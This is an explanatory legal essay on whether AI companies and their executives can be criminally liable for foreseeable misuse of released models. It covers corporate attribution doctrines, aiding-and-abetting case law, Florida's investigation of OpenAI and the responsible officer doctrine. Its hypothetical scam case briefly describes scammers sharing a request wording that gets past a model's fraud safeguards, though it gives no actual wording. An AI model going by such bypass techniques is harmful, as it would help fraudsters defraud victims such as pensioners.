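# Criminal responsibility for releasing an AI model: officer liability and collective corporate knowledge

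## How criminal law attributes a crime to a company and its managers

Corporate criminal liability determines when a company, as distinct from the people who work for it, is guilty of a crime. The rules on officer liability can make a director or senior manager personally responsible for a crime that happened in the business. Both matter to companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models, because outsiders can use a released model to commit crimes such as fraud. The user who commits the fraud is guilty of it, but it is much harder to say whether the company or its executives are also criminally responsible for foreseeable misuse, meaning harmful use by a third party that a careful company would have expected. A large part of the difficulty is that the knowledge and choices behind a release are usually divided among many people.

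Two doctrines from American law offer a way around this. Under the responsible officer doctrine, a court can convict an officer who had the authority to prevent or correct a violation and did not, even if the officer did not know about it. Under the collective knowledge doctrine, a court combines what separate employees knew and attributes all of it to the company. Both doctrines depart from the ordinary rules of guilt, so they are hard to understand without knowing those rules.

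### Act and state of mind

A crime normally has two parts, a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind, which lawyers call mens rea. Foster's *Mens Rea* (2021), a report for the US Congress, traces the idea to a roughly thousand-year-old Latin maxim that an act is not culpable unless the mind is guilty. The prohibited act can include possessing something or failing to do what the law requires.

Criminal law ranks states of mind from purpose down to negligence. The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026) illustrates them with a glass in a crowded rooftop restaurant. A patron who throws the glass at a rival fan below, hoping to hit him, acts with purpose, or intent. A patron who drops it on the crowd, practically certain that it will hit someone but not aiming at anyone, acts knowingly. If a patron puts the glass on the ledge and it falls and hits a passer-by,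 the patron was reckless if aware of a substantial risk that someone would knock it off, and negligent if the danger never came to mind but a reasonable person would have seen it.

Strict liability is the level below negligence, where the prosecution need not prove any guilty state of mind (mens rea). In an English case from around 2000, the owners of a newsagent's shop were guilty even though they were out when an assistant sold a lottery ticket to a child under 16. Foster explains that American courts usually presume that a crime requires mens rea even where the statute is silent, but make an exception for public welfare offences, the regulatory crimes that protect public health and safety.

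An executive who believes a fact is probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it is wilfully blind, which the law treats as knowledge. Simply failing to ask is at most negligence.

### Why a company needs an attribution rule

A company has no mind of its own. In *Corporate Criminal Liability* (2022), the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, describes talk of a company "intending" a takeover bid as a convenient shorthand. The Commission finds that acts are much easier to attribute to a company than states of mind. When an employee drives a dangerous lorry on the firm's business, both the driver and the firm are "using" it. When a shop assistant sells something, the shop is also selling it. Companies can therefore be held liable for strict liability offences fairly easily. For offences that require fault, a court needs an attribution rule, which settles whose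 acts and whose state of mind count as the company's.

Lawyers once avoided the problem of attributing serious crimes to corporations by denying that corporations could commit them. Some critics still object that fining a company punishes shareholders who did nothing wrong. The usual reply is that shareholders profit from good management and accept the risk of bad management, and it is unclear why criminal mismanagement should be different. In *Forms of Robot Liability*, the legal scholar Thomas Weigend regards corporate criminal responsibility as a pragmatic way to prevent crime and doubts that it is consistent as theory. He still accepts that it is useful when a firm's products cause deaths and nobody can identify who introduced the defect.

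### The American rule: any employee will do

US federal law has the broadest rule for attributing crimes to companies. Under this rule, called respondeat superior, a company is guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of their job and at least partly for the company's benefit.

The rule entered federal criminal law through a case about secret discounts on sugar shipments. For most of the relevant period in 1904, the published railway rate from New York to Detroit was 23 cents per 100 pounds. Two traffic managers of the New York Central railroad agreed by letter that a Detroit sugar dealer would in effect pay 18 cents. The shippers paid the full rate, then claimed the difference back from the railroad. The arrangement kept the sugar from going by water, but it broke the Elkins Act, a federal statute against such rebates. A jury convicted the railroad on six counts, and the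 fines totaled $108,000.

The railroad objected that neither its board nor its shareholders had authorised any crime, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad Co. v. United States* (1909). The managers had authority to set rates, and the Court saw no good reason why a company should not be "charged with the knowledge and purposes" of agents acting within their authority. It reasoned that the railroad took the profit and that the law against rebates had not worked while only individuals faced punishment.

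Robert Thomas (2021), in *Corporate Criminal Law Is Too Broad*, calls this attribution rule an accidental doctrine. Congress had written it into one statute, and lower courts then applied it to others that did not contain it. Courts have also weakened the requirement that the crime benefit the company, so it is now enough that the company could have gained. A judge in *St. Johnsbury Trucking Company, Inc. v. United States* observed that federal courts had generally not distinguished between employees by rank, and that the guilty knowledge of any employee acting within the job would usually suffice.

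The standard complaint about this rule is that it covers too much, since a company can be guilty because of one rogue employee whom its managers tried hard to stop. Thomas agrees, but thinks it is worse that the rule also covers too little. The company's guilt derives from an employee's guilt, so the prosecution needs a single employee who meets every element of the crime. If one employee did the act and another had the knowledge, neither committed a crime that could be attributed to the company. Large organisations are designed to divide work in this way. Thomas thinks this partly explains why prosecutors bring so few cases against big public companies compared with very small firms. He also cites a finding from moral psychology that people blame an organisation most readily when the wrong was dispersed through it, which is when the rule fails to apply.

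### The English rule: only the people at the top

English law took a much narrower path. In the leading case, a poster in a Tesco supermarket in September 1969 advertised Radiant washing powder at the reduced price of 2s. 11d. The evening before the offence, an assistant noticed that the reduced packets had run out, filled the shelf with full-price ones and did not tell the store manager. The manager wrote "All special offers O.K." in his record book without checking that shelf. A pensioner who had come for the offer had to pay 3s. 11d. and complained to an inspector.

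The prosecutor charged Tesco itself. The statute gave a defence to anyone who had taken all reasonable precautions and whose offence was due to "another person". The outcome depended on whether the store manager was another person or was, for legal purposes, Tesco.

In *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords held that a store manager was "another person", distinct from the company, and Tesco escaped conviction. Lord Reid reasoned that some people act *as* the company rather than on its behalf, so their minds are its mind. They are normally the board, the managing director and perhaps other superior officers, together with anyone to whom the board has given full discretion over part of the management. The store manager was not one of them because he took orders from three layers of supervisors between him and the board. This is the identification doctrine, often known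 by its test of the company's "directing mind and will". Months later the Court of Appeal applied it strictly, quashing a company's conviction for corruption because the trial judge had let the jury think that a housing manager's dishonesty alone might be enough.

The prosecution in *Tesco* had argued that liability would push employers to take more care. Lord Reid answered that an employer who has already done everything possible cannot do more. He also denied that the rule favoured big firms, because the store manager was in the same position as a small shopkeeper and could himself be prosecuted. The first answer is strong for a company that has a good system, but the second has since lost force. When Tesco was later charged with selling an age-restricted video to a child, the High Court refused to believe that Parliament wanted the large company acquitted and the lone shopkeeper convicted.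 It treated the knowledge of the employee who made the sale as Tesco's own.

In that video case, the court applied a special rule fitted to one narrow offence. Parliament can write such rules too, and the Law Commission cites a 2015 statute on supplying specialist printing equipment for criminal purposes. Under that statute, a company is treated as knowing a fact about a supply if the person responsible for the supply knows it. Broad offences such as fraud rarely have such a provision, so the general doctrine mattered most for them. Parliament has now widened the range of people whose offences count as the company's. Since 29 June 2026, as the law firm Osborne Clarke explains, any offence that a senior manager commits within the scope of their authority is also the company's offence, but someone senior must still commit the whole offence.

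### Who decides to release a model

The deployment decision covers whether to release an AI model, with what safeguards, and whether to keep it available once problems appear. Published safety frameworks show fairly well how companies divide this decision at senior levels.

Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends the safeguards that a powerful model needs. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The group works largely from documents. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, and advises leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI (2025) told governments before the Paris AI summit that the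 board committee has the power to delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved.

Below that level, the work is spread across several teams. When OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) described a job that spans the research, policy and product teams and includes running capability evaluations, setting risk thresholds and deciding when a model needs more safeguards. Evaluators test models before release. Abuse investigators typically see what customers are doing with models already on the market. Product managers weigh fixes against features and launch dates.

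Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees separate from the board. Since April 2026, under version 3.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic must brief the trust regularly, and the trust can request outside review of the company's risk reports. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes a further check in the policy's earlier version 3.0. The board and the trust both had to approve a decision to go ahead if it rested partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what already exists.

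These arrangements are sensible engineering, and nothing suggests that anyone designed them to hide guilt, but they condense information as it moves up the company. They also concentrate on the gravest dangers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, has risk tiers for cyber offense, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), harmful manipulation and loss of control. It has no separate tier for ordinary consumer fraud, so a warning about scams may well travel through product channels and never reach the senior safety group.

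### The impersonation-scam example

A fictional company is about to release a new model. One of its evaluators tests the safeguards meant to stop the model from helping with impersonation scams, in which a fraudster poses as a bank or a relative. The safeguards fail in 12% of attempts, and the evaluator files a report. Elsewhere in the company, an abuse analyst sees that scammers are already sharing a way of wording requests that bypasses the same safeguards, and logs it. A product lead knows that a fix is waiting but has not heard about the scammers, and postpones the fix to keep the launch date. The chief executive receives a one-page summary in which the remaining risk is rated acceptable, with no mention of the 12% failure rate or the bypass. The chief executive approves the release, and a user then defrauds pensioners of their savings with the bypass.

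An attribution rule needs something to attribute, so there must first be an underlying offence. Suppose, purely for the example, that a statute made it a crime to release a model knowing that scammers can get past its safeguards and are doing so. (Whether any real offence comes close is a separate matter.)

The evaluator knew that the safeguards failed, but not that scammers had noticed, and reported the problem. The analyst knew about the scammers, but neither of them released the model. The product lead seems more culpable, because putting a launch date ahead of a safety fix might be reckless, depending on what the lead understood about the danger. But the lead lacked the knowledge this offence requires. The chief executive did release the model. A more careful executive would perhaps have asked how often the safeguards failed, and a prosecutor could call the failure to ask negligent. It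 was not wilful blindness, though, because the chief executive had no suspicion to avoid confirming.

The company also escapes liability. Respondeat superior can attribute even a junior analyst's crime to the company, but here no single employee both released the model and knew the crucial facts. By contrast, the New York Central's traffic managers set the illegal rate themselves and knew what they were doing. Under the identification doctrine, the chief executive's mind counts as the company's, but the chief executive lacks the necessary knowledge. The broader English rule for senior managers fails for the same reason.

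A small change to the facts would change this result. If the analyst's log had reached the chief executive before the approval, both the executive and the company would be guilty under the ordinary rules. The result also depends on the offence. Under strict liability, the company would be guilty whatever anyone knew. For offences of negligence, the Law Commission suggests that a court should be able to find the company negligent even if no individual was. The example fits that idea rather well, because a careful company would have reported the 12% and the bypass together.

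Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, warns that harm from AI may leave real victims and no obvious person to punish. It is mainly concerned with models that behave in ways their makers could not predict. The harm in the pensioners' case was predictable, because the company's own test had shown the weakness and its analyst had watched scammers exploit it. The obstacle to a conviction is the way the company divided its work. A court would overcome it under the responsible officer doctrine by considering what the chief executive had the power to prevent, or under the collective knowledge doctrine by treating the evaluator's report and the analyst's log as the company's knowledge. The remaining question is which doctrine, if either, should apply to the executive or the company.

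## When releasing a model that others misuse could be a crime

Neither doctrine can create a crime, and the impersonation-scam example relied on an invented statute. Without such a statute, a prosecutor has to charge the release of a model under offences that legislatures mostly wrote for other conduct. The main candidates are aiding and abetting the user's crime, reckless or negligent homicide if someone dies, and breach of a regulatory statute.

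### Aiding and abetting the user

Under US federal law, anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, commands, induces or procures" a crime is punishable as if they had committed it themselves. The Supreme Court's *Rosemond v. United States* (2014) is the main modern authority on what this requires. In that case, Justus Rosemond and two others drove to a park to sell a pound of marijuana. A buyer punched one of them and ran off with the drugs, and one of the sellers got out of the car and fired several shots. Witnesses disagreed about who fired, so prosecutors argued that Rosemond had either fired the gun himself or helped whoever did.

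The Court required an act that furthers the crime and an intent to facilitate it. The first requirement is easy to meet, because even slight help with any part of the crime is enough. Rosemond had helped with the drug sale, so it did not matter whether he had also helped with the gun. Supplying a model that writes a fraudster's scripts would probably meet this requirement too.

The intent requirement is much harder to meet. The helper's intent must cover the whole crime, and the Court repeated Judge Learned Hand's statement that the helper must take part "as in something that he wishes to bring about". Someone who actively joins a criminal scheme with full knowledge of it has that intent, even if they join reluctantly. But the helper must gain that knowledge while they can still walk away. The trial judge had not told the jury this, so the Court sent the case back.

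*Rosemond* leaves open whether someone in roughly an AI company's position can be an accomplice. In a footnote, the U.S. Supreme Court set aside people who help a crime only incidentally, such as a gun-shop owner who sells to a criminal "knowing but not caring how the gun will be used". It declined to say what facts, if any, would make such a seller an accomplice. Justice Alito, dissenting in part, noted some tension in the Court's earlier cases, because some required purpose while in others knowledge seemed to be enough. A prosecutor could use that uncertainty against a developer that knew about misuse and did not care.

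Later rulings have made the argument harder. In the Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man who died in an ISIS attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Facebook, Twitter and Google for damages. They alleged that the companies knew ISIS was recruiting and raising money on their platforms and did too little to remove the group. The Court held unanimously that this, even if true, would not amount to aiding and abetting the attack, which required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in it. The companies had treated ISIS like their other users, and the plaintiffs could identify no duty to remove it.

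*Taamneh* was a civil case, and the Court called the civil and criminal rules roughly similar rather than identical (quoted by the law firm Rieders Travis). But the Court relied partly on criminal cases, including *Rosemond*. It would be strange if a company that did not owe damages for aiding a crime were guilty of the crime on the same facts.

Mexico's lawsuit against American gun manufacturers came closer to criminal law, because Mexico had to show that the manufacturers aided and abetted gun dealers' crimes. The Court unanimously rejected the claim in June 2025. Justice Kagan reasoned that an ordinary merchant is not liable for criminal misuse of its goods, even if it knows that some buyers will misuse them (extracts in *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). She contrasted this with a mail-order pharmacy whose conviction the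 Court upheld in 1943. The pharmacy sold one small-town doctor at least 5,000 half-grain morphine tablets a month, roughly 300 times what an average physician needed. It gave him special discounts and pressed him to buy more, after the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a supplier.

The Court ruled on related questions three more times in 2026. In March it decided that an internet provider, Cox, was not liable for its customers' music piracy. A company is liable for customers' copyright infringement only if it induces the infringement or sells a service tailored to it, and knowing that some customers will infringe is not enough (Kirkland & Ellis, 2026). Two justices objected that this narrowed the law unnecessarily, but they agreed that Cox lacked the necessary intent (Axios, *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case*, 2026). A June ruling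 on drug patents likewise required active steps to encourage infringement (Mayer Brown, *Supreme Court Holds That To State A Claim For Inducing Patent Infringement*, 2026). Later that month, *Cisco v. Doe* ended aiding-and-abetting claims under the Torture Victim Protection Act (FBT Gibbons, *Supreme Court Closes the Door on Alien Tort Claims*, 2026). *Cisco* is less useful here because it concerned whether anyone could bring such claims at all. None of the three was a criminal case, but they offer little support for treating knowledge as complicity.

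Criminal prosecutions of online and delivery businesses fit the same pattern. Just Security compares Backpage, a classified-ads site, with the courier company FedEx. Backpage's staff edited prostitution advertisements to disguise them and coached advertisers on getting past its own moderators. Two of its officers pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted three more. Prosecutors also charged FedEx with shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated official warnings, but they dropped the case four days into the trial. FedEx had given the pharmacies the same service as everyone else. (The main Backpage charges were not technically for aiding and abetting, but they needed a similar intent.)

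By that standard, a developer would be at serious risk of criminal liability if it tuned a model for scammers or taught them to evade its safeguards. One that sells the same general-purpose model to everybody and catches only some of the scammers looks much more like FedEx.

A prosecutor's one good reply is that Twitter carried posts ISIS had written, whereas a chatbot composes a fresh answer for the person asking. That is more substantial help than hosting, and under *Taamneh*, courts may accept weaker proof of knowledge where the assistance is greater. The prosecutor would still have to show that someone meant to assist the crime.

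### Foreseeing, knowing and intending

A developer with hundreds of millions of users can be practically certain that some of them will attempt fraud, and practical certainty normally counts as knowledge. But this knowledge is about its users as a group, so it may not amount to a guilty mind for aiding and abetting. Aiding and abetting usually concerns a specific crime, and the developer may have no idea who will commit one, when or against whom.

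Foreseeable misuse requires even less, because misuse can be foreseeable even if nobody at the company has thought about it. In the scam example, the evaluator's 12% failure rate made fraud foreseeable. The analyst actually knew that scammers were using a particular bypass. If the log had also identified an account being used to defraud pensioners, and the company had left it open, the company would have known about a particular offender. Even then, a prosecutor would need to show that someone at the company wanted the fraud to succeed, or had joined in it knowingly enough for a jury to infer that they did.

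The timing rule from *Rosemond* oddly leaves a company that runs a model on its own servers more exposed than one that has published the model's weights, the files anyone needs to run it. The hosting company can withdraw the model at any time, so it can still act on a warning it receives months after launch. A company that has published the weights cannot recall them, so what it learns afterwards comes too late to show that it intended to help. However, the Cox ruling suggests that continuing to serve known wrongdoers is not enough by itself to make the hosting company liable.

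A company can be certain that it is contributing to thousands of frauds and be innocent, while someone who knowingly helps with one is guilty. This may seem perverse, but the Court reasoned in *Taamneh* that the alternative would make almost any communications provider liable for its customers' crimes. That reasoning is persuasive for telephones but less so for chatbots, which developers can train to refuse. But Justice Kagan's opinion in the Mexican case expressly covers companies that could do more to prevent misuse, and they are still not accomplices. Treating AI developers differently would therefore require new legislation.

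Some legislatures have lowered the requirement for convicting people who help others commit crimes. New York's offence of criminal facilitation covers someone who gives another person the means to commit a crime, believing that the person probably intends to commit one. In England, the Serious Crime Act 2007 makes it an offence to do something capable of assisting a crime, believing that the crime will happen and that the act will assist it. Acting reasonably is a defence. Neither law was written for AI companies, and New York's wording fits supplying a known customer better than releasing a model to the anonymous public. But both are closer than ordinary complicity to the invented statute in the scam example.

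### Reckless and negligent homicide

If a user kills someone, prosecutors could instead charge the company itself with causing the death. They would not have to show that the company shared the killer's purpose. Recklessness or negligence would be enough, though criminal courts generally expect the negligence to be gross. Florida's manslaughter statute, for example, covers killing by "culpable negligence".

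Even so, prosecutors have struggled to convict manufacturers. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people. According to Just Security, prosecutors argued that Ford's executives knew about the design flaw and put cost savings first, but the jury acquitted the company. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber. They charged the backup driver, who investigators found had been distracted by a streaming device.

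The facts were far worse in *People v. Knoller*, a California case about two large dogs that killed a neighbour. Marjorie Knoller had seen or heard of about 30 incidents in which the dogs were out of control or threatening, and she admitted she was not strong enough to hold them. She still took them through her apartment building without muzzles. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder, and the California Supreme Court later explained that this form of murder requires a defendant to be aware that they are endangering another person's life. Just Security suggests that a comparable AI developer would have received repeated, credible warnings of specific and imminent harm, then refused to adopt feasible safeguards. A general report that a model sometimes answers dangerous questions would fall far short of such warnings.

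These cases also don't involve another person choosing to do the harm, which is the hardest feature of AI misuse. Traditionally, a free, deliberate and informed act by someone else breaks the chain of causation. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), a man prepared a syringe of heroin for another man, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords held that the supplier was not guilty of manslaughter, because the user had freely chosen to inject the drug. If a court applied the same reasoning to a chatbot, it would treat a user's decision to shoot someone, rather than the developer's release of the model, as the legal cause of the death.

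American courts are often more flexible and ask whether the other person's act was reasonably foreseeable. In 2024, Michigan juries convicted James and Jennifer Crumbley of involuntary manslaughter after their 15-year-old son killed four students at his school with a gun his father had bought him. On the morning of the shooting, the school showed both parents a violent drawing he had made, and they did not take him home. An appeals court had allowed the case to go to trial because a jury could find that the shooting was a foreseeable result of what the parents did.

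The Crumbley case shows that people who make a killing possible can be criminally responsible for it even though the killer chose freely. But the parents had a specific warning about their son and knew he had access to a gun. A developer rarely knows that much about a user unless its staff have reviewed the user's conversations. A prosecutor could avoid the causation problem by charging aiding and abetting, which treats the helper as sharing in the user's crime, but would then have to prove intent. A homicide charge based on recklessness or negligence does not require that proof.

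### Breach of a regulatory statute

A legislature can avoid both difficulties by making some part of the deployment decision an offence. It could forbid a company to release a powerful model without testing it, or require the company to report and repair a known bypass within a set time. The company would commit the crime by breaching the duty, whether or not a user later hurt anyone. The statute would set the required state of mind, and a public welfare offence might require none. Prosecutors would not need to argue that the company should have foreseen the misuse, because the legislature would have settled that question when it imposed the duty.

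Such a statute is hard to find. California's 2025 law on frontier models relies on civil penalties. Canada's proposed offence of knowingly or recklessly making a harmful AI system available lapsed with its bill in 2025. The criminal penalties that Florida's attorney general proposed in September 2026 had not yet been drafted.

A statutory duty could also help a prosecutor who alleges aiding and abetting. In the Mexican case, the Court noted that failing to act rarely makes someone an accomplice unless they had an independent duty to act. But a duty might not be enough. In *Taamneh*, the Court said that even a duty to remove users would not have turned the platforms' distant inaction into knowing and substantial help.

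### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

Florida is testing how far existing offences reach. On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, then a student there, with murder and attempted murder. Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) reports that court filings show more than 200 AI messages in evidence. Perry's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026) reports that, shortly before the attack, Ikner asked ChatGPT when the campus was busiest, how Florida punishes school shooters and how many victims it takes to attract media attention.

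Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI on 21 April 2026, based on a theory of complicity. He told reporters that if the chatbot were a person, it would face a charge as "a principal in first-degree murder" (Gold, 2026, *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT maker OpenAI*). In Florida, a principal is anyone who commits a crime or who aids, abets or counsels it.

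*Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists what the state subpoenaed. Prosecutors asked for just over two years of OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten themselves or others, and on reporting crimes to the police. They also asked for organisation charts showing executives and senior managers on three dates (the last was the day of the shooting), a list of every employee working on ChatGPT, and OpenAI's public statements about the shooting.

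Those documents would show who was in charge of what, and which rules applied when Ikner was using ChatGPT. They would be a natural starting point for a case about managers who had the power to prevent harm. They would provide much less evidence of intent. The published list does not include internal emails, safety test results or records of which employees, if any, had seen Ikner's conversations.

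OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokeswoman said that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from many public sources and had not encouraged harmful activity, according to Schneider (2026), in *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*. Encouragement would be good evidence of intent. The public availability of the answers supports OpenAI's case that it was offering an ordinary information service, but information can still count as help if the criminal could have found it elsewhere.

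By September, Uthmeier was talking more about OpenAI's executives. He acknowledged that the state "can't lock up a company behind bars", Perry reports, and said that his office was looking at the people who run it. He asked "What intentionality was there?" and how aware they had been of the crimes. The investigation had by then expanded to cover the killings of two University of South Florida students, because the main suspect had used ChatGPT. Florida has also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In a separate civil suit, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

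Florida had announced no criminal charges against OpenAI or its executives by 29 September 2026. *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026), published that day, still described the criminal matter as an inquiry into possible charges.

### Would OpenAI be guilty if ChatGPT were a person?

Uthmeier's comparison suggests that OpenAI is guilty of murder because a person who gave Ikner those answers would be, and OpenAI's ChatGPT gave them.

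It is not clear that the person would be guilty. Under Florida's standard jury instruction, jurors must decide whether a helper had a conscious intent that the crime be done. Someone who tells a stranger when the student union is busy has no such intent. Most people would be alarmed if the stranger then asked how many victims it takes to get on the news, and anyone who kept giving useful answers would be in a much worse position. Even then, they might be closer to the gun-shop owner in *Rosemond* than to a willing accomplice. The full conversation may contain more damaging exchanges than the questions already public, so this part of the argument could be right.

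The next step, treating ChatGPT as if it were that person, assumes what prosecutors need to prove, because imagining a human in place of the software adds what a human would have understood and wanted. Florida's criminal law also applies to persons, and ChatGPT is not a person, whether or not a language model can be said to have intentions.

The argument also depends on ChatGPT's answers counting as OpenAI's acts, which is the easiest part to defend. Just Security cites a 2024 decision in which a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for a chatbot that had misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity. A criminal court might similarly treat a chatbot's words as the company's own. But the Air Canada claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so the tribunal had to find only carelessness, not an intent to mislead.

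Even if ChatGPT's answers counted as OpenAI's acts, prosecutors would still have to prove that the company had a guilty mind. If a human adviser on an OpenAI helpline had wanted the shooting to succeed, that intent might count as the company's, though it would be hard to argue that helping a killer was part of the adviser's job or benefited OpenAI. There was no such adviser, so prosecutors have to look for intent among the people who designed, released or supervised ChatGPT. Uthmeier's questions about executives are therefore more promising than his comparison of ChatGPT to a person.

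Evidence that executives knew ChatGPT was helping violent users and did nothing might support a manslaughter charge based on culpable negligence, if prosecutors could also show that the company's conduct caused the deaths. The same evidence would not prove that the executives intended a murder. In a manslaughter case, what employees had seen beforehand would matter a great deal, as it does in the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada.

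### Offences in the impersonation-scam example

The pensioners in the scam example lost money but did not die, so a homicide charge is not possible. The other possibilities depend on facts the example leaves out or on statutes that may not exist.

| Possible offence | What the prosecution would have to prove | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Aiding and abetting the fraud | Someone helped the fraudster and intended the fraud to succeed | Fails, because nobody at the company wanted the fraud |
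| Facilitation based on belief | Someone provided the means believing that a crime was probable or certain, depending on the statute | Doubtful, because the analyst knew about the scammers but the chief executive released the model |
| Fraud by the company itself | Someone knowingly lied about the safeguards to get money | Possible only if the company made false claims to customers or investors |
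| Breach of a regulatory statute | The company broke a specific duty, with whatever state of mind the statute requires | Possible if a criminal statute required it to fix or report the bypass |

The collective knowledge doctrine could help a prosecutor prove facilitation, because a court might combine the analyst's knowledge with the chief executive's decision. It would help less with aiding and abetting, because no employee had a criminal purpose. The responsible officer doctrine would be most useful if the company had broken a regulatory statute that required no guilty state of mind.

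## Strict liability for responsible officers

American courts developed the responsible officer doctrine from the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which forbids anyone to ship adulterated or misbranded food and drugs between states, or to cause such a shipment. Food counts as adulterated if it contains something harmful or if a company keeps it in conditions so dirty that it may have become contaminated. A first violation requires no guilty state of mind. It is a misdemeanour punishable by up to one year in prison, even if nobody at the company knew that anything was wrong. These are typical public welfare offences, and the courts had to decide which people inside a company could commit them.

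### The drug wholesaler

Joseph Dotterweich was president and general manager of the Buffalo Pharmacal Company, which bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them under its own label and resold them. Prosecutors charged him and the company with shipping misbranded and adulterated drugs. The jury convicted Dotterweich on all three counts but could not agree about the company, even though his guilt depended on the company's violation. He received a $500 fine and 60 days' probation. An appeals court reversed his conviction, reasoning that only the company could violate the Act, unless the company was a sham.

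In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court restored Dotterweich's conviction by five votes to four. Justice Frankfurter reasoned that a company can act only through people. If those people were immune, a dishonest firm could treat its fines as a "license fee" for illegitimate business, in the words of a congressional committee. He accepted that the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act put the risk on someone "otherwise innocent but standing in responsible relation to a public danger". Anyone with a responsible share in the shipment was guilty. He declined to say who that included, calling any definition "too treacherous", and left the matter to prosecutors, judges and juries.

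Justice Murphy, dissenting, pointed out that nobody had claimed that Dotterweich knew about the shipments. He also had a good argument from the drafting history. Early versions of the Act had expressly covered officers who "authorized, ordered, or did" the forbidden acts, and Congress had removed that clause. The majority answered that officers were already liable under the 1906 law, and that Congress had plainly wanted the new one tougher. That may be right, but even the clause Congress removed would not have covered an officer who had done nothing.

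### The supermarket president

John Park ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 its inspectors spent 12 days at the Baltimore warehouse and found signs of rodents there too, including mouse droppings beside bales of lime Jello and a hole chewed in one bale. The FDA wrote again in January 1972. Park spoke to the company's vice-president for legal affairs, who told him that the head of the Baltimore division was already dealing with the problem. In March the inspectors found the warehouse cleaner, but some of the food was still contaminated.

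Acme pleaded guilty and Park went to trial. He testified that he had assigned sanitation to "dependable subordinates" and could not have done anything more constructive. On cross-examination he admitted that he was responsible for sanitation across the company and that his system was not "working perfectly". The jury convicted him, and the judge fined him $50 on each of five counts.

An appeals court ordered a new trial because the jury might have convicted Park without finding any "wrongful action" on his part. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision 6–3 in *United States v. Park* (1975). Chief Justice Burger held that the Act requires managers to find and correct violations and, above all, to set up measures that prevent them. He conceded that this duty was "demanding, and perhaps onerous". An officer who has authority over a problem and fails to deal with it breaches this duty, and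 the prosecution need not prove any further wrongful act.

The prosecution could also use the Philadelphia letter against Park. The letter had given him reason to doubt his system of delegation more than a year before the inspectors went to Baltimore, which made it harder for him to argue that he had reasonably trusted his staff.

### What makes an officer guilty

After *Park*, an officer is guilty if four things are true:

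1. Someone in the company violated the statute.
2. The officer's position carried the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly.
3. The officer did not prevent or correct it.
4. Doing so was not objectively impossible.

An officer who claims to have been powerless to prevent the violation must first produce some evidence, and the prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the officer did have the power. A job title alone is not supposed to be enough for a conviction. The judge told Park's jury that it did not have to convict him just because he was president.

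The size of the company is also a weak defence. The U.S. Supreme Court remarked that even if nobody could control daily conditions in 874 shops, a chief executive might still be able to keep 16 warehouses clean.

### Which crimes it covers

The doctrine is a way of interpreting particular statutes, so it does not apply to every crime committed within a company. According to *Park*, courts in older cases had convicted managers for failing to act where the statute required no "consciousness of wrongdoing". If a crime requires intent, as fraud does, an officer cannot be convicted merely for having authority over the person who committed it. The 1938 Act makes the same distinction. A violation committed with intent to defraud or mislead is a felony punishable by up to three years in prison, and prosecutors must prove that intent.

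Congress has adopted part of the doctrine in environmental law. For criminal purposes, both the Clean Water Act and the Clean Air Act define a "person" to include "any responsible corporate officer". But most of the crimes in those statutes require negligence or knowledge, and the definition does not remove that requirement. A prosecutor who charges a factory manager with knowingly polluting a river must generally still prove that the manager knew about the discharge. A legislature could therefore copy the phrase "responsible corporate officer" into an AI statute without creating strict liability.

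### Why convict an officer who did not know?

The argument for the doctrine has four premises. First, the public cannot protect itself, because a shopper has no way to test a pill or inspect a warehouse. Second, officers can protect the public, or at least have what Frankfurter called "the opportunity of informing themselves" before the goods go out. Third, officers chose their jobs, and Burger thought the public could demand vigilance from people who "voluntarily assume positions of authority" in businesses that affect its health. Fourth, the penalty is small, so a mistaken conviction does limited damage.

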